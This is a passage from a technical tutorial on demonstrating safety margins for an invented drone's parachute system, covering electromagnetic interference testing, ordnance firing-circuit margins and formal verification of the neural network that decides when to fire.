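An EMC laboratory is the obvious place to measure the effect, and most such equipment has to be tested in one anyway. The US military EMC standard MIL-STD-461H, dated 17 April 2026, replaced a revision from 2015. According to In Compliance Magazine's *MIL-STD-461H*, by a member of the standard's working group, it adds no new requirements and mostly clarifies the old ones. Interference Technology also describes it as a procedural refinement, and reports that laboratories now have to document their test set-ups with photographs and dimensions.

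Technicians expose the equipment to radio fields between 10 kHz and 40 GHz, though the range and strength depend on where it will operate. They also inject currents directly into its cables, because laboratory cables are often too short to pick up low-frequency fields as they would in an aircraft. Further tests imitate switching pulses, lightning and static discharge. In the radio tests, they step through the frequencies, wait at least three seconds at each one and watch for malfunctions. If they see a malfunction, they lower the level until the equipment recovers, lower it by another 6 dB, and then raise it to find the threshold of susceptibility, which is the level at which the problem returns.

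The drone's team learns from a threshold when the parachute fires, but they need the size of the error in the readings to define the disturbance set. They can measure it in the same test session by recording the raw readings of a stationary drone. Any change in measured acceleration while the transmitter is on is then an error, even if the network does not respond to it.

The timing of the test signals also affects the error the drone records. The standard radio tests switch the signal on and off 1,000 times a second, with equal time on and off. That is exactly ten times the drone's reading rate, so with perfect clocks and no filter before the converter, every reading would fall at the same point in the cycle. The drone would record a constant error or, if the readings fell while the signal was off, no error. With a filter, it would record roughly half the full offset.

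The pulse tests have a similar weakness. The Department of Defense warns that a pulse may upset a processor only if it arrives while the processor is reading an input, and specifies 30 pulses a second to give enough chances for this to happen. But the drone takes 100 readings a second, so without clock drift the pulses would strike at only three points in its 10-millisecond cycle, however long the test lasted. The lightning test avoids this by using irregular intervals. For radio fields, the standard lets a customer ask for other modulations, and the drone's team should use the mast's actual message pattern.

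### Whether passing the tests is enough

The Department of Defense claims only "reasonable confidence" that equipment that passes the standard's tests will work in its intended environment. It says that equipment may meet stronger fields than the test limits. It also acknowledges that high-frequency radio has caused many problems through the cables of aircraft and other platforms, although the same equipment rarely showed problems in the laboratory's radiated-field test. The standard therefore includes a test that injects current into cables.

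Armstrong and Pissoort argue that no amount of immunity testing can establish functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronics working correctly. One reason is their calculation of 207 years for a small digital system. They add that raising the test level does not help, because a digital system's behaviour in one state does not predict its behaviour in another.

Armstrong and Pissoort also point out that once equipment is in use, its connectors corrode, two disturbances may arrive together, and people hold phones much closer to it than the tests assume. They cite a mains filter that lost 20 dB of attenuation at full load and temperature. On the invented drone, the same loss would raise the interference at the amplifier from 100 mV to 1 V. The offset grows with the square of the interference, so the error would rise from 0.4 to 40 m/s², unless the amplifier reached its limit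 first.

The required level of safety makes the problem worse. According to Armstrong's *Managing Risks Due to EMI Needs More Than Immunity Testing*, electromagnetic interference (EMI) is typically allotted a tenth of the acceptable risk. If the whole system may cause at most one death per million people a year, interference may cause at most one per ten million. Demonstrating that rate by trials alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million years of operation without a failure.

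Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal, and the other side concedes much of the argument. *EMC Risk Management*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, accepts that no test campaign of reasonable length can cover every combination of operating modes and frequencies. The best practical reply is implicit in MIL-STD-461H, which calls for testing in the most susceptible operating mode and in enough other modes to exercise all the circuitry, rather than in every possible state. Armstrong still wants equipment to pass the ordinary tests throughout its life, because equipment that keeps shutting itself down in response to everyday interference is a nuisance, and its owners may disable the safety functions.

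The 207-year calculation is a persuasive objection to relying on tests of the complete machine that record only its final action. The drone's team can divide the problem into measurement and proof. A field's effect on the accelerometer's amplifier depends on a few physical conditions, such as temperature and the accelerometer's output voltage, and hardly at all on the barometer's reading. Technicians can therefore measure the resulting error at a manageable number of settings, and a mathematical proof can then cover every combination of readings the network might receive. This approach fails for interference inside the processor, whose effect may depend on what the processor is doing at that instant. It also doesn't answer the objections about ageing and future transmitters.

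Armstrong recommends two approaches to those problems. One is heavy shielding and filtering with enough margin to keep working after years of wear, which may weigh too much for a drone. The other is to design the electronics to detect or tolerate the errors that get through, for example with different types of sensor, error-correcting codes and regular self-tests. IEEE (2021), the engineering association, published IEEE 1848, a standard for the second approach. It provides techniques for managing the risks of electromagnetic disturbances, from specification through to disposal, and supplements an earlier international standard on EMC and functional safety.

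Pissoort and Armstrong (2023) write in *An Overview of IEEE Std 1848-2020* that a set of these techniques, competently chosen and applied, can supply the EMI part of the evidence. A version of the standard for machinery has been in development since 2023 (IEEE, 2025). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2024) lists similar techniques for medical devices. Many of the techniques work best when the equipment can switch to a safe state as soon as it detects an error. A machine tool can do this by stopping, but the drone has no safe state in the air, because not firing during a real fall is dangerous.

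### The drone's disturbance set

For the invented drone, the calculation from the field to the amplifier predicted an error of 0.4 m/s² at 20 V/m. Suppose the team then exposes the drone to that field in a laboratory, using the mast's message pattern, and the largest error in the recorded readings is also 0.4 m/s².

The team can't use this value unadjusted, because the field in the laboratory may have been weaker than the instruments indicated. MIL-STD-461H allows measurement systems a tolerance of 3 dB. If the true field was 3 dB below 20 V/m, it was only about 14 V/m, and a true 20 V/m field would be 1.41 times as strong. The offset grows with the square of the field, so at 20 V/m it could be twice as large, or 0.8 m/s². The standard forbids laboratories to use this tolerance when they decide whether equipment passes, but a team can still allow for it in a disturbance set.

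The duration comes from the mast. Its messages last at most 100 milliseconds, with at least a second between them, and the recorded readings return to normal as soon as each message ends. At 100 readings a second, one message affects up to ten readings in a row. The accelerometer's part of the disturbance set is therefore:

- For up to ten consecutive readings, each error lies anywhere between −0.8 and +0.8 m/s².
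- For at least the next 100 readings, the error is 0.

These errors are added to recorded flight data, which already contain the sensor's ordinary noise and bias. The set allows a different error at each of the ten readings, although rectification would usually shift them all in the same direction. This makes the proof harder than it needs to be but covers messages whose strength varies. The team has to derive a bound for the barometer in the same way and let both errors occur together, since one message reaches both sensors.

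The set leaves out some errors smaller than 0.8 m/s². The surgical team's sensor was off by about 0.6 m/s² for minutes, far longer than 100 milliseconds, so a proof for this set would not cover that error. The drone's team has to choose an accelerometer that does not recalibrate itself in flight, or add a lasting bias to the set. The team also has to revise the set if a stronger transmitter appears on the route or the filter deteriorates.

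An engineer could easily rule out this disturbance as a trigger for the survey drone's fixed rule. In a hover, it lowers the measured acceleration from 9.81 to 9.01 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, while the rule fires only if the measurement stays below 3 m/s² for 0.3 seconds. No comparison this simple works for the network, because its score might reach 0 on some untested combination of these errors.

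## Showing a margin on the firing circuit

A transmitter strong enough to disturb the drone's accelerometer also drives a current along the leads to the parachute's initiator, and the network cannot affect that current. The Department of Defense mentions numerous reports of radio energy setting off the automatic inflators that aircrew wear, both on flight decks and in the air. It also mentions accidental firings of rockets and missiles aboard Navy ships, with catastrophic loss of life.

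To show that this will not happen to the drone, its team needs to know how much current the initiator withstands and how much the strongest expected field induces.

### How a current fires the initiator

The bridgewire is a thin wire that touches a heat-sensitive explosive. A current I through a wire of resistance R produces heat at the rate I²R, and the wire loses heat faster the hotter it gets. If T is the wire's temperature rise, C the heat needed to warm it by 1 °C, and K the heat it loses per second for each degree, then

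C × dT/dt = I²R − K × T

A steady current warms the wire until its heat loss equals the heating, at T = I²R/K. The initiator does not fire if the explosive ignites only at a higher temperature.

The numbers in this example are invented, like the drone. If 1 A eventually warms the drone's bridgewire by 300 °C, 0.5 A warms it by only 75 °C, because the heating grows with the square of the current. To fire the parachute on purpose, the driver sends 5 A, which heats the wire 25 times as fast as 1 A and ignites the charge in under a millisecond.

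The ratio C/K, called the thermal time constant, determines how the wire responds to pulses. If it is 10 milliseconds and a radar sends a thousand short pulses a second, the wire barely cools between pulses, so its temperature depends on the radar's average power. Some initiators without a bridgewire respond fast enough to follow each pulse, so peak power matters for them. Between 2.7 and 3.6 GHz, the Department of Defense's 2010 table for ordnance not launched from warships gives a peak field of 12,667 V/m and an average of 1,533 V/m. Because power is proportional to the square of the field, the peak power is 68 times the average. A tester who mistook a fast initiator for a slow one would underestimate the stress by the same factor.

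Makers usually state the no-fire level as a direct current, although the interference alternates millions of times a second. Engineers have disagreed about whether a direct-current level is good enough. In 2010, the Department of Defense reported that the space community measured no-fire levels with radio-frequency current, while direct-current levels had worked well everywhere else. *MIL-STD-464D*, a review in *In Compliance* magazine by an industry representative to the standard's working group, calls the radio-frequency measurement "completely debunked" but gives no evidence. The Department has since removed its advice that space projects base their margins on that measurement.

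### What the no-fire current asserts

Initiators of the same design can differ slightly in how thick the wire is or how tightly the explosive is packed against it. The no-fire current, with its 0.1% limit and 95% confidence, therefore describes the design as a whole.

The maker can support the claim directly by passing 1 A through a large sample of initiators. If the true firing rate were 0.1%, the chance that none of n initiators fired would be 0.999^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 2,995. If one initiator fired, the maker would need a total sample of about 4,740 to support the same claim.

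Makers need far fewer initiators if they vary the current. In an up-and-down test, often called a Bruceton test, the tester starts near the expected firing level, then lowers the current slightly after each initiator that fires and raises it slightly after each one that doesn't. The tester uses each initiator only once, because a current too weak to fire it may still desensitise it. The currents soon settle around the level at which half of the initiators fire, and the mix of results near that level gives an estimate of the spread.

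In an example with invented figures, the drone's supplier tests 50 initiators in this way and estimates an average firing current of 1.27 A with a standard deviation of 0.06 A. If the firing currents follow a bell curve, 0.1% of them are below 1.08 A, which is 3.09 standard deviations below the average. But 50 results give only a rough estimate of the average and an even rougher one of the spread, so the supplier subtracts a further 0.08 A to reach 95% confidence and states a no-fire current of 1 A.

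With the smaller sample, the result depends on the shape of the curve far from where the supplier tested. If one initiator in 500 had a nicked wire and fired well below 1 A, the claim of 0.1% would be false, but a sample of 50 would have only a 10% chance of including one. The Department of Defense also accepts alternatives to a large sample, and refers makers of one-amp, one-watt initiators to the methods in its specification MIL-DTL-23659.

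The 95% refers to the test procedure. If the procedure's assumptions held and the supplier repeated it many times, at least 95% of the currents it stated would satisfy the 0.1% limit. This does not mean that a particular initiator has a 95% chance of being safe. Even if the supplier's claim is true, 1 A is not a safe current for a fleet, because exposing 10,000 drones to it could fire up to ten parachutes.

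### Why 16.5 dB and 6 dB

The Department of Defense therefore requires a margin of 16.5 dB below the no-fire level for safety, which allows about 0.15 A on the invented drone, and 6 dB for other purposes, which allows about 0.50 A.

The older 15% rule behind the safety margin comes from a cancelled standard, MIL-STD-1385, which allowed 45% of the no-fire current where safety was not at stake. The standard dates from 1974 or earlier, since the Naval Sea Systems Command's *Design Principles and Practices for Controlling Hazards of Electromagnetic Radiation to Ordnance* (1974) was a guide to applying it. The Department converted the percentages to decibels so that they would also apply to initiators without a bridgewire, for which a no-fire current may be meaningless. The 45% limit corresponds to 7 dB, but the Department set the new margin at 6 dB, which would have raised the drone's limit from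 0.45 to 0.50 A.

The Department gives no calculation for the 15% figure. It describes the size of a margin as an engineering judgment that balances the added weight and cost of too much margin against the accident risk of too little. The judgment also depends on how the engineers obtained the induced current. If they calculated it with a method that nobody has checked against tests on the same type of system, the Department considers margins as large as 30 dB realistic.

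The Department of the Air Force's *Hazards of Electromagnetic Radiation to Ordnance (HERO) Certification and Management* (2025) keeps the 16.5 and 6 dB margins for conventional ordnance but requires 20 dB for safety-related initiators in intercontinental missiles. The two main US space launch ranges also use 20 dB. The table applies these margins to the invented drone:

| Margin | Where it applies | Induced current allowed | Bridgewire temperature rise |
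|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dB | Purposes other than safety | 0.50 A | 75 °C |
| 16.5 dB | Safety | 0.15 A | 7 °C |
| 20 dB | Intercontinental missiles and US space launch ranges | 0.10 A | 3 °C |
| 30 dB | A calculation without supporting tests | 0.03 A | 0.3 °C |

The drone's parachute needs the 16.5 dB safety margin because firing it into turning propellers could bring the drone down. For most weapons, an initiator that no longer fires is only a reliability problem, so 6 dB is enough. But a desensitised initiator on the drone could leave it without a parachute in a fall, so the team should apply the 16.5 dB margin to desensitisation too.

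An initiator that needs more current to fire would make the margin easier to meet. With a no-fire current of 2 A, the drone could tolerate 0.30 A of interference. But the battery and driver would also have to supply a stronger firing pulse, even when the battery is cold and nearly empty, so the Department of Defense recommends choosing the highest no-fire level that still lets the system work.

### What revision D changed

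The figures above come from revision C of MIL-STD-464. The Department of Defense released revision D on 24 December 2020. According to In Compliance, the ordnance margins kept the same values but moved from section 5.1, on margins in general, to section 5.9.3, on radio hazards to ordnance. Section 5.1 now requires a margin of at least 6 dB for safety-critical equipment unless a later section sets a different one. An engineer who read only section 5.1 could therefore allow 0.50 A in the drone's initiator when the limit is 0.15 A.

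The Department also changed the definition of the no-fire stimulus. Revision C defined it as the largest stimulus that did not fire more than 0.1% of initiators within five minutes. Revision D removes the five-minute period and adds that the stimulus must not degrade the initiators. The definition now also covers missed actuation, because a degraded initiator may not fire when commanded. To show that 1 A does no damage, a maker has to fire the surviving initiators afterwards and check that they respond like new ones. The maker should also state how long the current flowed, because the body of an initiator warms more slowly than its wire.

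There is no sign of a revision E, and the Department of the Air Force still cited the December 2020 edition in July 2025.

### Testing the drone in a radio field

A calculation can show whether the drone needs a test. If the initiator leads pick up as much current as the worst aircraft cables, the 20 V/m field on the drone's routes induces 30 mA. The margin is then 30.5 dB, which is just enough to rely on the calculation without supporting tests.

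But the drone also travels by lorry and waits in depots, where nobody has measured the electric fields. Suppose the team therefore designs the firing circuit for 200 V/m, the level that the Department of Defense set in 2010 for ordnance in storage and transport at frequencies up to 400 MHz. The calculated current is then 0.30 A, twice the safety limit, so the team has to measure the actual current.

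The Department of Defense's *Electromagnetic Environmental Effects to Ordnance Guide Part 2* (2022) contains the procedures for verifying the margins. In outline, technicians take a drone built to the production design and replace its initiator with an inert one that has the same bridgewire but no explosive. They then fit a temperature sensor to the bridgewire or a current probe to the leads. The instrument must not alter the current it measures. A metal cable from the sensor to a recorder would act as another antenna, so optical fibre is better.

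Before switching on the transmitter, the technicians pass known direct currents through the bridgewire and record how much each one warms it. On the invented drone, 0.15 A warms it by about 7 °C. The test uses this rise as its limit, so any radio-frequency current that warms the wire more is too strong.

They then expose the drone to the field at one frequency after another. Leads pick up the most energy when they resonate, for example when they are about half a wavelength long. Half-metre leads might resonate near 300 MHz, so a test that jumped from 200 to 400 MHz could miss the peak. The Department of Defense recommends testing at every known resonance. A continuous sweep would be better, but is usually impractical at such strong fields.

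At each frequency, the technicians vary the direction and polarisation of the field and wait for the wire to reach its final temperature. They also repeat the test in the conditions the drone passes through between the factory and flight, because a connector can let in energy when unplugged that it would block when connected. They base the margin on the highest reading at any frequency.

Suppose the two most informative readings are these:

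| Frequency | Temperature rise | Induced current | Margin below 1 A | Result against 16.5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MHz | 1.1 °C | 0.06 A | 24.4 dB | Passes |
| 300 MHz | 13.2 °C | 0.21 A | 13.6 dB | Fails by 2.9 dB |

The drone fails, although 0.21 A is only about a fifth of the no-fire current and would pass if only the 6 dB margin applied. The team could twist the leads, shield them or add a filter. It then has to repeat the test at all frequencies, because a filter can move the resonance to a frequency where the drone previously passed.

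Some of the required margin covers errors in the test itself. Suppose the field strength is uncertain by 3 dB, the temperature measurement by 2 dB and the repeatability by 2 dB. Adding these gives 7 dB, but all three errors are unlikely to be at their worst at once. The Department of Defense says engineers more commonly take the square root of the sum of the squares, which here is √(9 + 4 + 4), or about 4.1 dB. This leaves about 12.4 dB of the 16.5 dB margin, a factor of about four in current, for differences between drones and for ageing.

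A drone that passes still needs some distance from transmitters. The Department of the Air Force normally keeps transmitters at least 10 feet (3 m) from ordnance that it has certified as safe. A 5-watt handheld radio produces about 4 V/m at that distance, but if its antenna touches the equipment, it can create a hazard that can't be predicted from the general field strength.

### Scaling up a weak test

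Many laboratories cannot produce 200 V/m at every frequency. Revision C lets engineers test with a weaker field and scale up the result if the component responds linearly, as a hot bridgewire does, because the induced current is then proportional to the field. At 50 V/m, the firing circuit of the drone that failed at 300 MHz would carry about 0.053 A. Multiplying by four gives the same 0.21 A as before at 200 V/m, so the drone still fails, even though the unscaled current looks safe.

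The bridgewire's temperature rise follows the square of the current, so when the current is multiplied by four, the temperature rise must be multiplied by 16. At 50 V/m, the bridgewire would warm by 0.83 °C. Multiplying by 16 gives 13.2 °C, so the drone fails. An engineer who multiplied by four would get 3.3 °C and pass an unsafe drone.

A weak field may also produce no detectable response. Revision C then requires the engineer to assume the smallest response that the instrument could have detected. If the drone's instrument detects currents from 0.02 A upwards, a test at 50 V/m that detects nothing gives a scaled response of 0.08 A, which passes. At 20 V/m, the scaled response is 0.20 A, so the test cannot show the required margin.

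Revision C forbids scaling for components that do not respond linearly, such as semiconductor-bridge initiators, which use a small piece of semiconductor instead of a wire. The semiconductor's resistance changes as it heats up, so doubling the field may not double the current, and an initiator that responds only slightly in a weak field may fire in a strong one.

The same problem can arise in leads that end at an ordinary bridgewire. A filter with a magnetic core may block weak interference well but saturate when the current is strong and let more through. The team should check that the whole path responds linearly, for example by comparing the currents at 25, 50 and 100 V/m.

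Section 5.1 of revision D no longer contains the scaling rule. In Compliance attributes the section's shorter text to the ordnance margins having moved to section 5.9.3, but does not quote the rule from there. A team working to revision D should therefore check the wording of section 5.9.3 before relying on a scaled result.

### When the only result is fire or no fire

For some initiators, no measurable quantity shows how close they are to firing. Engineers can then run a go/no-go test, in which they expose live initiators to the test environment and count how many fire. They may also use a go/no-go test for static discharge from a technician's hand, which lasts about a microsecond. To imitate this discharge, the Department of Defense specifies a small capacitor charged to 25,000 volts, which discharges into the ordnance through a resistor. The ordnance must neither fire nor lose its ability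 to fire.

A go/no-go test needs many more items because each one shows only whether it fired. An initiator that barely survived looks the same as one that was never close to firing. If none fire, testing 29 initiators shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% would fire. Showing that fewer than 1% would fire takes 299, and showing fewer than 0.1% takes the same 2,995 as before.

The test shows a margin only if the sample also survives a stronger field than the drone will encounter. A margin of 16.5 dB above 200 V/m requires a field of about 1,340 V/m. Supporting the full 0.1% claim separately at each of 50 frequencies would use up almost 150,000 initiators, because the team could not reuse the survivors.

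An instrumented test avoids this because the supplier has already done the firing tests, using bare initiators and direct current. The team only has to measure how much the drone's wiring heats the same type of bridgewire.

### The driver and the command

The driver's switches could come close to connecting the battery while the bridgewire stays cold, and the margin on the bridgewire would not show this. The Department of Defense therefore also requires protection against interference that operates a powered firing circuit, and uses the peak field to test it. The drone's technicians would repeat the exposure with the driver switched on and the command line inactive, and watch the bridgewire for a pulse.

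This is again a go/no-go test. Switches do not respond linearly, so engineers cannot scale up a result from a weak field, but they can test above the required level. If the driver stays off at both the required 200 V/m and at 400 V/m, they have some evidence of a 6 dB margin, although the driver might still respond to a different modulation or behave differently when hot.

Even after the team improves the wiring and the drone passes all of these tests, the parachute will open if a corrupted accelerometer reading brings g to 0. The network will send its normal command and the driver will supply 5 A, as designed. The team still has to show that the errors in its disturbance set cannot bring g to 0.

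## Showing a margin on the network's decision

The drone's team compared the current induced in the wiring with the current that the initiator withstands. They have to make a similar comparison for the network, between the errors in the readings and the errors that would bring g to 0. The simplest version covers a single decision. Noise that persists over many decisions can also change how the drone flies, which needs a separate analysis.

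### The property to prove

Suppose the invented drone's network takes the last ten readings from each of its two sensors, so that its input x is a list of 20 numbers. Let S contain every input that the network could receive, without interference, while the drone must not fire. Let D be the disturbance set. The team wants to prove that

g(x + e) > 0 for every x in S and every e in D

In the worst case, all ten accelerometer readings are off by up to 0.8 m/s² at once, and the barometer readings are off too.

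Fink and colleagues give the general form of such properties, which is that the output must lie in a set Y whenever the input lies in a set X. They note that most tools solve only a local version, where X surrounds one fixed input. For the drone, a local proof might cover one moment of a recorded hover, but not the next decision 10 milliseconds later. The team would rather prove the property for a whole region of inputs, such as every combination of readings that can occur in a hover.

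A region wide enough for every manoeuvre also contains real falls, in which g should reach 0. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on verifying controllers, handles conditional requirements by rewriting "if" as "or". For the drone, the verifier would have to show that, for every x and e, either x describes a real fall or g(x + e) is above 0. Someone still has to define a real fall in terms of the readings, and a mistake in that definition would undermine the proof as much as a mathematical error would.

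### Limiting how fast the score can change

The quickest kind of proof puts a limit on the network's sensitivity. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for g if

|g(x + e) − g(x)| ≤ L × ε

whenever no reading is off by more than ε. The score can then fall by at most L × ε, so it stays above 0 as long as ε is less than g(x)/L. This ratio is the certified radius, the size of input error within which the decision provably does not change.

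To find L, an engineer can add up the absolute values of the weights that lead into each neuron and keep the largest sum in each layer. Between layers, many networks apply the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU never increases the difference between two values, so for these networks the product of the layers' largest sums is a valid L.

A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, even for a large network. But the product assumes that every layer is at its worst case at the same time, and the overestimates multiply. If each of five layers overestimates by a factor of 2, L is 32 times too large, which makes the certified radius 32 times too small. A tighter method calculates limits on the derivatives of g, which describe how fast g changes with each reading. According to Li and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN) can compute such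 limits over a whole region.

L has to hold for every input the errors can produce. The team can't find it by changing the readings slightly in a hover and measuring the change in g, because that gives the slope at only one point, and the network may be much steeper a short distance away.

If the certified radius is smaller than the error, the method returns "unknown". It never shows that a property is false, because it doesn't search for an error that would make the drone fire.

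### The drone's decision margin

Suppose the team proves that g changes by at most 2 for each m/s² of accelerometer error, over the whole region of flight states and errors. Because one radio message disturbs both sensors, the team scales the barometer's error with the accelerometer's, and the limit of 2 includes the effect of both.

In a steady hover, g is 4. The certified radius is 4/2 = 2 m/s², which is 2.5 times the error of 0.8 m/s² in the disturbance set. The margin is 20 log10(2/0.8), or about 8 dB.

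In a hard turn, g drops to 0.5. The certified radius is then 0.25 m/s², less than a third of the error, and the margin is −10 dB.

The drone's margin is −10 dB, its margin during a hard turn, because interference can arrive during a turn as easily as during a hover. If the drone turns hard for 1% of an hour's flight and hovers for the rest, the network makes 3,600 decisions without a proof during those 36 seconds of turning. Averaging over the flight would hide this, because the average certified radius is 1.98 m/s², which corresponds to a margin of 7.9 dB.

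A negative margin does not mean that the parachute will fire in a turn. The limit of 2 holds for the whole region, and the network may be less sensitive during turns. If the team could prove a limit below 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63 per m/s², for the inputs that occur in turns, no disturbance in the set could fire the parachute there either. To find out, they need to analyze the network more closely.

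### Propagating bounds through a small network

An invented network with one input and two neurons shows how a crude limit can miss a valid proof. Its input e is the accelerometer error in m/s², and it calculates

h1 = ReLU(e + 0.4)

h2 = ReLU(e)

g = 0.1 + h1 − h2

Without an error, h1 is 0.4, h2 is 0 and g is 0.5, as in the drone's hard turn. Each neuron can change g by at most 1 per m/s², so the layer-by-layer method gives L = 2. The certified radius is again 0.25 m/s², so the answer for errors up to 0.8 m/s² is "unknown".

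Interval propagation instead calculates the range of values that each neuron can take:

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| e | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| e + 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| h1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| h2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| g = 0.1 + h1 − h2 | 0.1 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.7 | 0.1 + 1.2 − 0 = 1.3 |

The lowest value is below 0, so the answer is still "unknown". But g can't reach −0.7, because h1 is 0 only if e is −0.4 or less, and h2 is 0.8 only if e is 0.8. The intervals don't capture that both neurons depend on the same error.

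Linear bound propagation keeps track of this by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines in e. A low value of g comes from a small h1 and a large h2, so the proof needs a line below h1 and a line above h2. For a ReLU whose input z ranges from l (below 0) to u (above 0), Li and colleagues give these lines:

α × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l)/(u − l)

Here α can be any number from 0 to 1. For h2, l is −0.8 and u is 0.8, so h2 is at most 0.5e + 0.4. With α = 0.5, h1 is at least 0.5e + 0.2. Then

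g ≥ 0.1 + (0.5e + 0.2) − (0.5e + 0.4) = −0.1

The terms in e cancel, and the bound improves from −0.7 to −0.1. No other choice of α gives a better bound, so the answer is still "unknown".

The next step, called branch-and-bound, splits the range of errors and treats each part separately. If e is between −0.8 and 0, h2 is exactly 0. Since h1 can't be negative, g is at least 0.1. If e is between 0 and 0.8, both neurons pass on their inputs unchanged, so g = 0.1 + (e + 0.4) − e = 0.5. The score is above 0 in both parts, which proves the property for every error up to 0.8 m/s². The state is therefore safe, even though the crude limit gave it a margin of −10 dB.

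### What α,β-CROWN does with a full network

For a larger network, α,β-CROWN works backwards from g, replacing each layer with straight-line bounds until it has a single linear expression in the inputs that lies below g. The final check is easy because a linear expression takes its lowest value over a box at a corner. The α refers to the slopes, which the tool adjusts to get the tightest bound, and the β refers to how it includes splits in the bounds.

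Li and colleagues describe three stages. The tool first searches for a counterexample, an allowed input that breaks the property, by repeatedly moving many trial inputs in the direction that lowers g. If it finds none, it computes the bounds once for the whole box. If these are inconclusive, it starts splitting, and continues until it has proved every part, found a counterexample, or run out of time.

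"Verified" means that g is above 0 for every input in the box, not just the ones the tool tried. "Falsified" comes with a counterexample, which on the drone would be a list of 20 readings that the engineers can replay. "Unknown" usually means the tool ran out of time, which is little evidence of whether the network is safe.

A single pass through the network takes about as long as calculating its gradients, a routine step in training. Splitting takes a lot of computation because the number of parts can grow exponentially, although a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once. Halving the range of each of the drone's 20 inputs just once would produce 2^20 boxes, or about a million. The tool therefore chooses which input to split next by estimating how much each one affects the bound. It can also split on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative.

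For the drone's hard turn, the team should give α,β-CROWN the region of turning states together with the disturbance set. A proof would remove the −10 dB result. A counterexample would confirm that the network needs changing, and the team could add it to the training data. If the result is "unknown", the team has to treat the turn as unproved.

### Voting on noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's weights by changing how the controller decides. The controller makes many copies of the readings, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, runs the network on all of them, and fires only if most copies give g at or below 0.

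Suppose a noisy copy leads to "don't fire" with probability p. If an error e now shifts the original readings, the noisy copies before and after the shift still overlap, so a result that was very common before can't suddenly become rare. In the worst case, the probability of "don't fire" drops to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖e‖/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ‖e‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The majority vote is still against firing if this probability is above one half, which holds whenever ‖e‖ is less than the certified radius, σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

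This radius limits the combined size of the errors, so the team can't compare it directly with 0.8 m/s². Leaving the barometer aside, ten errors of 0.8 m/s² have a combined size of 0.8 × √10, or 2.53 m/s². Suppose σ is 1 m/s². The team has to estimate p by sampling. If none of 1,000 noisy copies leads to firing, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 2.46 m/s², just short of the required 2.53 m/s². With 10,000 copies and no firing, p is at least 99.93% and the radius is 3.2 m/s², which is enough.

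The guarantee is statistical, so if the team certifies 1,000 recorded states at 99.9% confidence each, up to one certificate may be wrong on average. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so the drone has to run that vote in flight. With 1,000 copies per decision, its processor would have to run the network 100,000 times a second, and a finite vote would still occasionally differ from the true majority.

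The method suits networks that are too large for bound propagation, because it only needs their outputs. It returns "unknown" when too many noisy copies lead to firing, which could easily happen in the hard turn, where g is already low. Voting also changes the response to a real fall, so the team would have to check again for missed actuations. For a network as small as the drone's, bound propagation is the better choice.

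### How large a network the tools can handle

Developers of verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 92% and PyRAT third with 79%.

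The winner's results varied widely between sets of problems:

| Problems | Inputs | Network parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 6 | 275 | 68 | 12 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 of 186 |
| TinyImageNet, image recognition | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 177 of 200 |
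| Vision transformers, image recognition | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, image recognition | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 of 18 |

The drone's network most resembles the first two rows. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons in six layers and advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days to check and some checks did not finish, but three tools have now solved all 186 problems within a limit of under two minutes each. This is encouraging for the drone, though splitting is harder with its 20 inputs than with ACAS Xu's five.

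The difficulty depends on more than a network's size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG-16 problems, some of which alter only a single pixel. Transformers contain operations that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to enclose between straight lines. The percentages also depend on how the organisers and developers chose the problems. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a simple method could verify, so 123 of 200 understates how often the tool would succeed on ordinary images.

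A problem counts as "solved" even when the result is a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the property being checked. This was the result for 47 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems. For the drone, a counterexample would be an input that fires the parachute in ordinary flight.

### Whether to believe a proof

A verifier is a program and may contain errors. A false proof is the most serious error for the drone, because it would look exactly like a real one. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. In the main track, α,β-CROWN had one penalty, NeuralSAT 94 and Vibecheck none. These counts include penalties for counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check, so they do not show how many proofs were false.

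The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They can refute a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. The tool ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, and received no penalty on them. Its proofs may have been correct, but the developers of that problem set had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

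Some problem sets address this by including properties with known answers, or counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. Ladner and colleagues also want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until that is routine, the drone's team could run two verifiers with independent code and accept a property only if both prove it. They should also check what "verified" means for each tool. SobolBox, for example, bases its answer on sampled inputs, and its developer acknowledges that the answer is not a sound proof.

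### How far the comparison with the firing circuit goes

The decibel figures for the drone's decision were introduced for this example by analogy with the firing circuit. They make it easy to see how far the certified radius exceeds the expected error, but some reasoning that works for the firing circuit leads to wrong conclusions about the network.

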